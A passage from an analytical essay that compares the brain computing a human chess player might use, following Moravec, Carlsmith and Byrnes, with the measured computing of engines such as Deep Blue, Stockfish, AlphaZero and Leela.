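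Because of this reuse, the shares for different tasks can add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose a person uses 20 percent of the brain for chess and 5 percent for recognising faces, and the face region lies entirely inside the chess region. A machine that imitated both regions would need 20 percent of the brain's computing, or perhaps a little more if it had to do both tasks at once. For a machine that only played chess, the share would still be 20 percent, even though some of that tissue also recognises faces. The machine might need to imitate much less of what the tissue does, but that saving is counted in e.

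Bilalić mentions a study by Boggan and colleagues in which better chess players did worse at perceiving faces, and suggests that the two skills may compete for the same brain tissue. If so, the amount of tissue available for chess may depend on what else a person has learned to do with it.

### How many neurons can be busy at once

Lennie mainly wanted to know how many neurons in the cortex can fire strongly at the same time. He worked out how much energy one nerve impulse uses, then divided the energy left over after upkeep by that amount. This gives an average of 0.16 impulses a second for each neuron, or about one every six seconds. Neurons doing a demanding task often fire much faster. If a strong signal means ten impulses in a fifth of a second, a rate of 50 a second, the cortex has enough energy for only 0.16/50 of its neurons, or 1 in 312, to fire that strongly at once, assuming all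 the others are silent.

The estimate depends on many measurements, some of them from rats. Lennie therefore repeated it with assumptions that all reduced the energy each impulse uses or increased the energy available. The average rose to 0.94 impulses a second, which would still allow only about 1 neuron in 53, or less than 2 percent, to signal strongly.

Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS is for a brain working normally, with very few neurons firing strongly at any moment. His 1,000 instructions a second per neuron is already an average over busy and quiet neurons, so using 1 in 312 as the tissue share would adjust for the quiet ones twice. That calculation would give chess a budget of about 320,000 MIPS, a tenth of Deep Blue's speed.

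A silent neuron can also carry information, as an unlit lamp on a control panel does. Different neurons fire from one moment to the next, so a player may use a large part of the cortex over a three-minute move. National Geographic's *10% Myth, 1% Fact?* similarly distinguishes Lennie's result from the popular belief that people use only a tenth of their brains. Regions that are quiet during one kind of thought become active during another.

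Lennie's result implies a limit on how much of the cortex can be highly active at once. If 3 percent of the neurons in an active region fire strongly, the energy supply can support less than 10 percent of the cortex at that level. If 1 neuron in 63 does (about 1.6 percent), which he thinks is more likely for strongly stimulated visual cortex, it can support about 20 percent. He suggests that the amount of active cortex could serve as a natural measure of how demanding a task is.

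This would be the most promising way to measure s if someone could do it during a game, but we would still have to decide what counts as the brain's full capacity. A player who had a tenth of the cortex working at full strength might be using 10 percent of the tissue and nearly 100 percent of what the brain can run at one time. The player's s would be 0.1 or close to 1, depending on which we call capacity.

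### Budgets for 1, 10 and 100 percent

We can still see what each share would imply. Take Moravec's brain of 100 million MIPS and set e to 1, so that a program has to do as much computing as the tissue the player uses. A share of 1 percent then gives

T = 10^14 × 0.01 × 1 = 10^12 instructions a second,

or 1 million MIPS. The table below adds the other two shares, and also the smaller brain figure that we get by using the retina's measured size.

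| Share of the brain used | Budget, if the brain is worth 100 million MIPS | Budget, if the brain is worth 4 to 7 million MIPS | Deep Blue's 3.2 million MIPS, compared with the first budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 million MIPS | 40,000 to 70,000 MIPS | 3.2 times as much |
| 10% | 10 million MIPS | 400,000 to 700,000 MIPS | about a third |
| 100% | 100 million MIPS | 4 to 7 million MIPS | about a thirtieth |

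None of these budgets is specific to a level of play. The calculation gives Kasparov and a beginner the same budget if they use the same share of the brain, and Duan's results for masters and novices suggest that they might.

Some very small shares look impossible, such as Moravec's 1991 fraction for ordinary players, one ten-millionth. If s accounted for the whole fraction, a player would be using 0.15 cubic millimetres of brain, which holds about 6,000 cortical neurons. A single voxel in Duan's maps is more than fifty times larger, and players activate regions of many voxels in several lobes on both sides. Unless nearly all that activity is irrelevant to the game, people use far more tissue than this, and the fraction must be small mostly because e is small. If s were 1 percent, e would be one hundred-thousandth. For ordinary players, the scans therefore support Moravec's view that people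 are inefficient at chess, provided that his figures for the brain and the computers are roughly right.

Chess can't use literally 100 percent of the brain. Some tissue keeps the heart and lungs going, and the default mode network becomes quieter during chess, though a quieter region may still be doing something useful. But the scans don't rule out chess using a half or a third of the brain's capacity, especially if capacity means what the brain can run at one time.

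The evidence fits 10 percent well. One percent seems low to me for the fourth meaning of tissue share. That is 15 cubic centimetres, or about 3 percent of the volume of the neocortex, and the visual areas and the frontal and parietal networks probably take up more than that. This is a judgement, because the researchers reported where activity occurred and how strong it was, not what fraction of the brain was active. A smaller share is easy to defend if you leave out tissue used only for seeing the board or paying attention to it.

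If Kasparov used between 1 and 100 percent of his brain for chess, e could be anywhere from 3.2 to 0.032. Because s, the share of the brain used, is alone uncertain by a factor of up to a hundred, the scans can't determine s × e with anything near the accuracy needed to check Moravec's brain figure against chess.

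## Playing chess and imitating the brain of a player

A person may use a great deal of brain for a task that takes almost no computing. Multiplication is the clearest example, since Moravec estimates that people calculate at less than one instruction a second. Suppose a firm wants to replace a clerk who multiplies numbers. It can buy a machine that carries out one instruction a second, or it can imitate the clerk's whole brain, which by Moravec's estimate takes a machine 10^14 times as fast. Both will give the same answers, except that a faithful imitation will also make the mistakes the clerk makes when concentration lapses.

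In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec explained that the rest of the clerk's brain is occupied with things like the smell of the ink, noise down the hall and family worries. These are distractions, because the clerk's work involves only a few symbols on a blank page, and one missed digit can spoil the result. Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century calculator could add with a few cogwheels and processed none of this, but a program that emulates the clerk has to compute it all along with the sums.

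Playing as well as someone is also different from playing like them. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) defines emulation as recreating the brain's internal architecture so that the behaviour follows from it, and simulation as matching only the outward behaviour. By these definitions, Deep Blue neither emulated nor simulated Kasparov. A program that predicted Kasparov's moves, including his mistakes, would simulate him, and it might need more computing than a program that plays at his level.

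### One machine imitating another

The same gap appears when one computer imitates another. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes two ways to multiply numbers on a laptop. The processor can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate the thousands of transistors and wires in a pocket calculator as it multiplies them. The simulation is slower by orders of magnitude.

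In December 2025 Byrnes added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce it perfectly struggled to run his emulator at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, whose clock was a thousand times as fast. Less faithful emulators had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, with patches for particular games. So the clock speed needed to play the same game differed about 120-fold, depending on how closely the program followed the original machine. A program that simulated every transistor couldn't run *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed on the fastest PC of 2011.

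Emulation is just as wasteful when a person imitates a computer. Deep Blue did the equivalent of 3.2 × 10^12 instructions a second, or about 5.8 × 10^14 in a three-minute move. By Moravec's rating, a person would need at least 18 million years to work through the instructions for one such move by hand. If we judged the human brain's ability to play chess by this figure, we'd conclude that nobody could finish a game. Yet Kasparov lost the match by only one point, because neither he nor Deep Blue had to reproduce the other's internal workings to play.

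### What grain changes

The computing power an emulation needs depends on its grain, the size of the unit whose function the program reproduces. Moravec's estimate uses the same grain as his retina programs. In 2000 he described it as a few hundred thousand calculations a second doing the job of a few hundred neurons.

He argued that changing the grain shifts the difficulty between the computer and the programmer. With a finer grain, such as one unit for each neuron, the computer has more work to do, perhaps much more, because the program can't use shortcuts that skip neurons. But the programmer has less to invent. Given good models of neurons and a wiring diagram of the brain, someone could run the network without knowing how it recognises a face.

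With a coarser grain, the program can use any method that produces the right result for a large piece of brain. The best such method should need less computing, but it is harder to find. Moravec said that sufficiently abstract programs might achieve humanlike intelligence on the PCs of 2000, though writing them might take lifetimes of work by geniuses. He said nobody knew whether this was possible or whether even the most efficient programs would need many times a PC's power.

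A chess engine works at about the coarsest grain possible, because any procedure that finds good moves can replace the whole player. By 2000, people had search for chess, but nobody had found a good procedure at that grain for most of what a brain does.

Moravec also imagined a compiler that could turn a neuron-by-neuron simulation into efficient code with the same inputs and outputs. He thought it would need superhuman mental power. But if it could exist, the computing power needed to run the simulation would be a very poor guide to how much the compiled code needed.

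### The price of emulation at different grains

In their 2008 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at different levels of detail. They multiplied the number of units by the operations per update and the updates per second.

| What the program reproduces | Units | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
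|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 |
| Impulses of single neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^15 compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of small molecules in the cells | 10^18 concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 |
| Movements of single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

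A compartment is a piece of a neuron small enough to have roughly the same voltage throughout. The computing estimate rises ten-billion-fold from the first row to the fourth, although the brain is the same. Carlsmith points out an error in the second row, whose entries multiply to 10^19, not 10^18.

Sandberg and Bostrom placed Moravec's estimate at the level of detail in the first row. They also listed two coarser levels, one that treats the brain as a network of regions and another that divides it into perhaps 100 to 1,000 modules, but put question marks instead of computing estimates for both. This fits Moravec's argument, since we can't estimate how much computing a module needs until we know what program could do the same job.

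According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought the most plausible levels of detail for brain emulation were those requiring 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOPS. There is good reason to copy a particular person's brain in fine detail, because a coarser copy might lose something that makes that person who they are, but this reason doesn't apply to choosing a chess move.

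Simulating neurons in detail can take far more computing than Moravec budgeted. Around 2006, researchers used an IBM supercomputer to simulate 22 million neurons, each divided into six compartments. The machine had a nominal speed of 11.5 trillion FLOP/s and took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. To run in real time at the same efficiency, it would have needed about 3 billion FLOP/s per neuron, compared with the 1,000 instructions per second that Moravec allowed. At that rate, a brain of 100 billion neurons would need about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly 3 million times Moravec's whole-brain figure.

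Programmers can sometimes avoid much of this computing without changing the grain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard description of the currents that produce nerve impulses, takes about 1,200 operations to simulate one neuron for a millisecond. Eugene Izhikevich derived a model from it that takes 13. By his own count, his model can reproduce 21 features of real neurons' behaviour, compared with 19 for the original, although its variables no longer stand for real currents. Simulating 100 billion neurons, without their branches and synapses, would take 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s with the Hodgkin–Huxley model and 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s with Izhikevich's. An estimate based only on the first model would therefore overstate the computing needed for that simulation about ninetyfold.

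Moravec may have made fine-grained emulation sound easier than it is. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of conditions. A detailed model published in 2024 covered 136 of the neurons and reproduced the worm's zigzag crawl. Simulating so few neurons takes little computing, but researchers lack measurements of what each neuron and connection does. Fine-grained emulation therefore requires this data instead of clever algorithms.

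Two papers from 2026 use much lower figures than most of those in the table, but neither figure is meant as the computing needed for a neuron-by-neuron copy. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, on the computing that civilisations could do, takes 10^16 FLOP/s as one "brain-equivalent", uncertain by a factor of ten either way. It uses this as a unit of comparison and doesn't claim that so much computing would reproduce a mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* uses Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for matching the brain's competence in a brain-like way. A chess engine doesn't have to work in a brain-like way, so that condition matters when applying the figure to chess.

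### How people choose a move

People and engines choose chess moves in very different ways. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared masters with weaker players and expected the masters to search more. According to Chase and Simon's summary of his results in *Perception in Chess* (1973), masters considered about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer. Masters quickly came up with the right moves to consider, while weaker players spent much of their time analysing bad ones. De Groot found that even grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations before they moved.

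He did find a large difference in memory. Masters who saw a position from a game for five seconds could put nearly all the pieces back in the right places. When he scattered the same pieces at random, the masters did no better than weaker players.

Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. For positions from the middle of a game, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly after one look, the amateur eight and the beginner four. On random boards, skill made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

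To explain this, Chase and Simon proposed that players remember "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that they recognise as single units. If a master can hold about five chunks in mind and remembers 20 or more pieces, each chunk must contain four or five pieces. Chase and Simon looked for the boundaries between chunks by timing how players put the pieces back. Players tended to place a few pieces quickly and then pause, and the researchers took a pause of two seconds or more as the start of a new chunk.

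Three players make a very small sample, though their results agreed with de Groot's. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo*, Fernand Gobet and Simon combined the available studies in 1996 and found that experts had a slight but reliable advantage even on random boards. Randomly placed pieces still form a few small familiar groups, which experts seem to recognize. This contradicts the original finding about random boards but supports the idea of chunks.

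Remembering a position is different from finding a move in it. Chase and Simon inferred that years of practice turn slow reasoning into fast recognition, so a master who claims to "see" the right move is describing it accurately. But search still matters. When Campitelli and Gobet gave players complex positions, the stronger players searched deeper and faster and considered more positions. De Groot may have missed this because his positions didn't require enough calculation.

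Even a player who searches hard examines far fewer positions than a chess engine. Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, could examine 36 billion during a three-minute move. A grandmaster who considers 100 continuations in the same time has to learn far more from each one. If the player uses a tenth of a brain capable of 10^14 instructions a second, that comes to about 18 trillion instructions for each continuation, while an ordinary computer doing Deep Blue's work would use about 16,000 for each position. These figures describe the capacity in use, and nobody has measured how much of that computing contributes to the choice of move.

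A master and an engine can find the same move by different methods. In a position where a bishop sacrifice wins, a master might recognise a weakened king, think of the sacrifice at once and check a few replies. An engine might search a huge number of lines and choose the sacrifice because it scores highest. Someone who saw only the move couldn't tell which method had produced it or how much computing it had taken. An emulation of the master would have to reproduce the recognition, including whatever the visual areas do in response to the board, while the engine needs none of it.

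### Why enough isn't the same as necessary

A working emulation of a strong player's brain would be like the brick bridge in Carlsmith's comparison: its budget would be enough for chess at that level, but perhaps far more than chess needs. In symbols, if T_min is the least computing with which any program could do the job, and E is the cost of an emulation that does it, then

T_min ≤ E.

Facts about the brain alone cannot set a lower bound on T_min. To show that chess needs at least a given amount of computing, we would have to show that no possible program, even one nobody has thought of, could play well enough with less.

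Emulations of a player's brain at different levels of detail can need different amounts of computation without contradicting each other, because each sets only an upper limit on what chess requires. If 10^15 is enough, an emulation that works at 10^22 still shows that chess is possible, but it uses more computation than necessary. The lower figure gives a tighter limit but is less certain, because a coarse emulation might leave out something the player needs. A detailed emulation is more likely to work, but its limit is so high that it is almost useless for planning a chess program.

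Carlsmith writes that none of his methods, including scaling up from the retina, is a direct guide to the minimum computing budget, because "the most efficient ways of performing tasks need not resemble the brain's ways". They need not resemble the ways of current artificial systems either, he says, so existing programs don't give us the minimum. His probability estimates cover everything a brain does, not just chess. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and less than 10 percent likely that more than 10^21 is required.

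Carlsmith also separates several things people might mean by the computing "equivalent" to a brain. One is the computing required to perform the brain's tasks by any method. Another adds that the program must work somewhat like a brain, which raises the problem of how much likeness to require. A third adds that people must be able to find the program through realistic training and engineering. Carlsmith reads Moravec's figure as probably closest to the first. But Moravec's argument about grain is largely about the third, since he chose a grain at which he thought programmers could find programs that work.

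If the chess program that needs the least computing is so strange that nobody will ever write it, its low requirement doesn't help anyone plan a project, and a budget based on emulating a player's brain might be the best guide available. For chess we don't have to rely on such a budget, because people have written many programs that we can measure.

### Could the brain already be close to the minimum?

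A serious objection is that evolution may have made the brain about as efficient as anything can be, because brains use a lot of energy and natural selection has had a very long time to cut waste. If so, the computation needed to emulate a brain would be close to the minimum, and we could use it as a budget.

The reply doesn't specify the level of detail at which to count the brain's computation. Evolution can't have made 10^15, 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s all close to the minimum for the same brain. If 10^15 is close, then 10^22 is ten million times too high. Someone who believes the brain is efficient still has to choose a level, and to do that they need to know which details of the tissue contribute to its performance.

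Evolution also favoured saving energy, space and materials rather than floating-point operations. A neuron may use chemistry to do something that takes a computer thousands of operations to imitate. A computer can multiply two long numbers in an instant, which a neuron can't. Byrnes guesses that programmers who understood the brain's methods could save a factor of about 100 by writing them efficiently for computer chips instead of simulating neurons. He says he gives no justification for that number, but he has good reason to expect some saving. For instance, he thinks the cerebellum, which has about half the brain's neurons, mostly compensates for how slowly neurons pass signals. If he's right, a faster machine could do without much of it.

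Byrnes describes two opposing views about evolution. One is that AI programs should eventually become far more efficient than the brain, because evolution was "barely even trying" to make people good at tasks such as writing code. The other is that evolution filled the brain with so much finely tuned machinery that programmers will need a long time to match it. He mostly rejects the second view and has doubts about the first. He thinks leaving out functions such as smell might reduce the computation needed by only about a factor of two.

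That factor of two is for a machine with broad human intelligence, which would still need most of what a brain does. A machine that only plays chess can also do without speech, walking and recognising friends. Even if the brain is an excellent compromise for all its jobs, it may not be efficient at any one of them.

The reply is weakest for multiplication. The rules are short and exact, the problem contains only a few digits, and people have to suppress most of their mental activity to do it. Chess also has exact rules and a small input, and it is recent, so it should be among the weaker cases too, though pattern recognition seems to help a chess player more than a clerk's thoughts about family help with multiplication. The reply is strongest for seeing and moving, where natural selection was strong and a machine has to handle much of the same large volume of information as an animal.

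Science is somewhere in between. Paul Christiano, who expects the brain to be close to maximally efficient at some tasks, said in 2018 that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, but that it wasn't clear how much better. He said that a program that plays chess much better than a person takes "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain".

Byrnes tried to check Christiano's remark with rough numbers. He guessed that a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million adjustable values, and a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. These numbers make the remark plausible as a claim about size. But an engine may run its network on thousands of positions before each move, so a network much smaller than a bee's brain could still use a lot of computation in a game.

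## How much computing strong chess has taken

Byrnes had to guess the size of a chess network, but we can measure how much computing a whole chess program uses. People have run engines on phones, cheap hobby computers and Google's specialised chips, and recorded their speeds and results. Programs of different designs have reached Kasparov's level with numbers of operations per move that differ by a factor of more than ten thousand, so no single amount of computing corresponds to chess at that level.

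### A phone against grandmasters

An early sign that strong chess no longer needed much computing came in August 2009. Pocket Fritz 4, running on a phone with a 528-megahertz processor, won nine games and drew one at the Mercosur Cup, a tournament in Buenos Aires with three grandmasters in the field. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) reports a performance rating of 2938. That is higher than Kasparov's peak rating, according to HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009*, a page by the maker of the program's engine. If the phone completed one instruction per clock cycle, it ran at about 530 MIPS, a six-thousandth of Moravec's MIPS figure for Deep Blue.

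But the phone played no one close to Kasparov's strength. Its ten opponents were rated between 2342 and 2522, with an average of 2427. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 95 percent is 511 points stronger than the opposition, which gives the phone a performance rating of 2938. One more draw in place of a win would have lowered that to 2809, and with ten wins the formula would have given no upper limit. The tournament shows that a 2009 phone was far better than ordinary grandmasters, but it's weak evidence of how the phone would do in a match with a world champion.

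### Stockfish on a slow computer

Stockfish, a free engine, is the perennial champion of computer chess. A hobbyist who signs as EvilNalu wanted to know how slow a computer would have to be for Stockfish to play only as well as the best humans. Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) reprints his account. He ran Stockfish 17.1 on a Raspberry Pi Zero W, a tiny computer whose processor he describes as essentially that of a fifteen-year-old budget phone. Stockfish examined only 2,200 positions a second but still easily beat Fritz Bahrain, a program that had drawn a match with Kramnik in 2002.

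To get a close match, he slowed the processor to 600 megahertz, or 1,600 positions a second, and cut the new version's thinking time. Its opponent was Stockfish 1.0, a much older version, on a fast PC. He rated Stockfish 1.0 at 2850, because he took Fritz to be worth 2800 and Stockfish 1.0 had done about 50 points better than that in 100 fast games. Stockfish 1.0 had 90 minutes plus 60 seconds a move, and the new version had a fifteenth of that, 6 minutes plus 4 seconds a move. The new version won 43 games, drew 33 and lost 24, for a rating of about 2900. When he halved its time, it won 22, drew 28 and lost 50, for a rating of about 2750.

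Kasparov's rating in 1997 was about 2815, so the longer of the two time limits was enough to reach it. A 600-megahertz processor given a fifteenth of the time does as much work per move as a 40-megahertz processor given all of it. This type of processor completes at most one instruction per cycle, so the program needed at most 40 million instructions per second (MIPS). Moravec rated Deep Blue 80,000 times higher. He rated the retina of one eye at 1,000 MIPS, which is 25 times higher.

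The weak point is the chain of opponents from Kramnik to Fritz to Stockfish 1.0 to Stockfish 17.1. Chance alone could easily shift the result of the last match by 30 points in either direction, and each earlier link adds some error. No person played the slowed program, and a person might have found weaknesses that another engine wouldn't. EvilNalu also points out that the computers of the 1980s with about this speed couldn't have held Stockfish's neural network. Anyone who distrusts the handicap matches can use 600 MIPS instead, because at 600 megahertz with normal thinking time the program was still too strong for its older rivals.

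An older experiment gives a similar answer by a different route. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) started with Stockfish 8, from 2016, and a rating of 3302 from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), where programs play only one another. The author then matched the program against itself with half the computing, over and over, and subtracted the points it lost each time. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports these ratings, among others:

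| Positions examined per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 8.7 million | 3288 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 8,500 | 2238 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Doubling the search from 8,500 positions to 17,000 added 201 points, but doubling it from 8.7 million to 17.5 million added only 14. The computing needed to gain another 100 points therefore depends greatly on how strong the program already is.

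A 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 could examine 6,200 positions a second with Stockfish 8, which is about 12,000 clock cycles per position. It could complete at most two instructions per cycle, so 137,000 positions take at most 3.3 billion instructions. With three minutes for each move, the program would need no more than about 20 MIPS. This is even less than 40 MIPS, but the higher figure is safer because the rating behind the lower one is extrapolated over seven halvings from a list that contains no people.

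The same author had claimed in 2020, in *Measuring hardware overhang*, that Stockfish could reach Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz 486 processor from 1994. A year later he moved the date to 1997. He had first estimated the speed of old computers from published MIPS ratings, but decided it was better to use speeds people had measured by running Stockfish. Both estimates assume 22.5 seconds a move, much less than a player has in a world championship.

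### How better judgement replaces search

Stockfish 17.1 reached a rating of 2900 while examining about 21,000 positions per move. Stockfish 8 needed several times as many for a similar rating, and with 17,000 it was rated only 2439. The two rating scales differ, but that cannot fully explain a gap of more than 400 points.

Newer versions of Stockfish judge each position better than Stockfish 8 did. Stockfish 8 scored positions with rules that people had written and tuned. Since version 12, Stockfish has used a small neural network, which takes longer to score each position. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that, on one computer, Stockfish 8 examined about 7.5 million positions a second and Stockfish 12 only 4.6 million. An engine that immediately recognises a bad position doesn't have to search several moves further to find that a piece is lost, so it can examine fewer positions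 without playing worse.

Some judgements are very hard to replace with search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a computer game in which the engine Leela Chess Zero was losing but built a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still scored the game as clearly won for the stronger side. A neural network of the kind Leela uses evaluated the position once and put the probability of a draw at 76 percent, and the game did end in a draw.

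However, the extra judgement takes more computing per position. On the Raspberry Pi, Stockfish 17.1 took about 375,000 clock cycles per position, thirty times as many as Stockfish 8 took on the old Pentium. Its 21,000 positions therefore come to about 8 billion instructions, more than twice the upper limit for Stockfish 8's 137,000 positions. On a modern PC, whose processor can multiply many small numbers at once, the network slows the search by less than half, so the processor may determine which version needs less computing to play at Kasparov's level.

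### AlphaZero and Stockfish 8

This trade is most extreme in AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Like AlphaGo, it guides its search with a large neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, played at one minute a move, in which AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

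It's tempting to conclude that AlphaZero needed about a thousandth of the computing. But Monroe and Chalmers estimate that its network takes 1.77 billion operations to evaluate one position. If AlphaZero ran the network on every position, one move took

80,000 positions × 60 seconds × 1.77 billion = 8.5 × 10^15 operations.

For Stockfish 8 we can use its speed on a 2.4-gigahertz Athlon processor, about 777,000 positions a second. That is 3,100 cycles per position, or at most 9,300 instructions, since an Athlon can complete up to three per cycle. Stockfish's move then took at most

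70 million positions × 60 seconds × 9,300 = 3.9 × 10^13 instructions.

AlphaZero did at least 200 times as many operations as Stockfish while examining almost 900 times fewer positions. It could do that many operations because it ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, which perform huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because AlphaZero also played better. Results from a second series of matches in 2018 can correct for this. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that AlphaZero stayed ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and fell behind with a thirtieth. Somewhere between those two they were equally strong, with AlphaZero still doing at least 6 to 20 times as many operations as Stockfish.

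The 2018 matches also show how much conditions can change a result. In 2017 Stockfish had one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed one minute per move. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that it had 32 gigabytes and 44 processor cores in the main 2018 match. According to Google DeepMind (2018), the time limit in that match was three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6. That is a lead of about 50 Elo points, half the 2017 lead. chess24 reports that AlphaZero also won when Stockfish had a book of stored openings.

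### From network size to operations per move

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind went further and removed the search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), they trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to predict how good a move is. The program scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without considering the opponent's replies.

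We can work out its computing from its size. The network reads a position and a candidate move as 79 symbols. It has 270 million adjustable numbers, and for each symbol it uses nearly every one of them in one multiplication and one addition. Scoring a single move therefore takes

270 million × 79 = 21 billion multiply-add steps.

With 20 legal moves to score, the total is about 427 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) lists the same number as the program's floating-point operations, so it seems to count each multiplication and its addition as one operation. Counting them separately gives about 850 billion operations. Ruoss and colleagues put the average number of legal moves closer to 30, which would raise that count to 1.3 trillion.

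To turn this into a compute budget, we also need a time limit. At three minutes a move, performing 1.3 trillion operations takes 7 billion FLOP/s. At five seconds a move, as in a fast game, the same program needs 260 billion FLOP/s to choose the same move.

A better design can greatly reduce the computing a chess program needs without making it weaker. Monroe and colleagues trained a new network for Leela, an open-source engine that uses AlphaZero's method. The network reads the board as 64 squares instead of a line of text, and has a component that helps it relate squares a piece could move between, such as two corners on the same diagonal. Most importantly, it ranks all the legal moves in one pass, so it doesn't have to run twenty times. It needs 7.6 billion operations per move, a fifty-sixth as many as DeepMind's program. In games among such programs, its rating was 2374 and DeepMind's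 was 2299, each with a margin of error of almost 40 points.

That player is very strong and uses no search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a test in which an earlier Leela network, also without search, won all five games against a person rated above 2100.

Even a little search makes these networks much stronger. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an older Leela network had a rating of 2292 when it played its first choice of move and 2858 when it could examine 400 positions. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) reports that a small Leela network examining 1,500 positions per move scored 59 percent against Stockfish 13 examining 60,000, and puts the network's rating at around 3050. Judging from the network's dimensions, each position takes about 190 million multiply-adds, so a move takes about 280 billion, which is less than DeepMind's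 program needs to play without search.

### Paying in advance

Programs that play without searching still depend on searches that other programs did beforehand. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each of 15.3 billion moves, a total of 8,864 days, or about 24 years, on one processor. Their network then learned to predict those evaluations. Leela's new network learned from games in which an older network had examined 600 positions before every move, so it could learn to choose, without searching, the moves the older one had found by searching.

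With a twentieth of a second for each legal move, Stockfish 16 was rated 2711 in the researchers' tournament, about 400 points above the network that had learned from it.

AlphaZero's training also took far more computing than any of its games. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs for nine hours to generate 44 million practice games, while AlphaZero played its matches on four TPUs. Those four would have needed about fifteen months to generate the practice games.

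Stockfish needs little computing to run in large part because so much was used to develop it. Monroe and colleagues note that the project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year. In his 1976 dispute with Moravec, McCarthy argued that the computers of the day were fast enough. For chess he was nearly right, since 40 MIPS is only about forty times the speed of a PDP-10. But programmers found the program that runs at 40 MIPS with the help of enormously faster computers, as Moravec's argument about trying out rival schemes would suggest.

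### The results side by side

The table uses each system's own playing conditions. An "operation" is an instruction for Stockfish and a multiply-add for the neural networks.

| System | Positions per move | Operations per move | Strength | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 4.8 million | 8.5 × 10^15 | about 100 points above Stockfish 8 | one minute a move |
| Stockfish 8, 2017 | 4.2 billion | up to 4 × 10^13 | about 100 points below AlphaZero | one minute a move |
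| Stockfish 8 with little search, 2021 test | 137,000 | up to 3 × 10^9 | 2977 | extrapolated from games between programs |
| DeepMind's transformer, 2024 | one pass for each legal move | 4 × 10^11 | 2299 or 2895 | fast games on Lichess, against programs or people |
| Small Leela network, 2024 | 1,500 | 3 × 10^11 | about 3050 | inferred from games against Stockfish 13 |
| Stockfish 17.1 on slow hardware, 2025 | 21,000 | up to 8 × 10^9 | about 2900 | against Stockfish 1.0 at tournament pace |
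| Leela's new network without search, 2026 | 1 | 8 × 10^9 | 2374 | on the same scale as the transformer's 2299 |

In fast games on the website Lichess, DeepMind's transformer earned a rating of 2895 against people and one almost 600 points lower against other programs. The network was the same, so the difference must come from the opponents. Perhaps programs punish small tactical errors that people miss when they are short of time. The higher rating is weak evidence that the transformer could match Kasparov in a championship match, because it comes from fast games on a website.

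Engines' ratings at full strength have the same problem. According to *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Stockfish 14 led CCRL's list for fast games in 2021 with 3745. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that CCRL's list for slower games gave Stockfish 3652 and Leela 3444 on 19 April 2026. Stockfish's rating is lower on the second list because the two lists use different scales, not because it became weaker. Despite its lower rating, Leela with networks of the new design beat Stockfish in the final of the TCEC Cup 11, a knockout event, and won two other large tournaments for engines.

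These problems matter less for a compute budget than for a ranking of engines. In the Stockfish 8 experiment, raising the rating from 2802 to 3030 took four times as much computing, so a 200-point error in a rating near Kasparov's level would make the budget wrong by a factor of about four. Equating instructions with multiply-adds might add an error of a factor of ten. Neither error is nearly large enough to explain the difference in computing between Deep Blue and a slowed-down Stockfish.

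### Kasparov's fraction, recalculated

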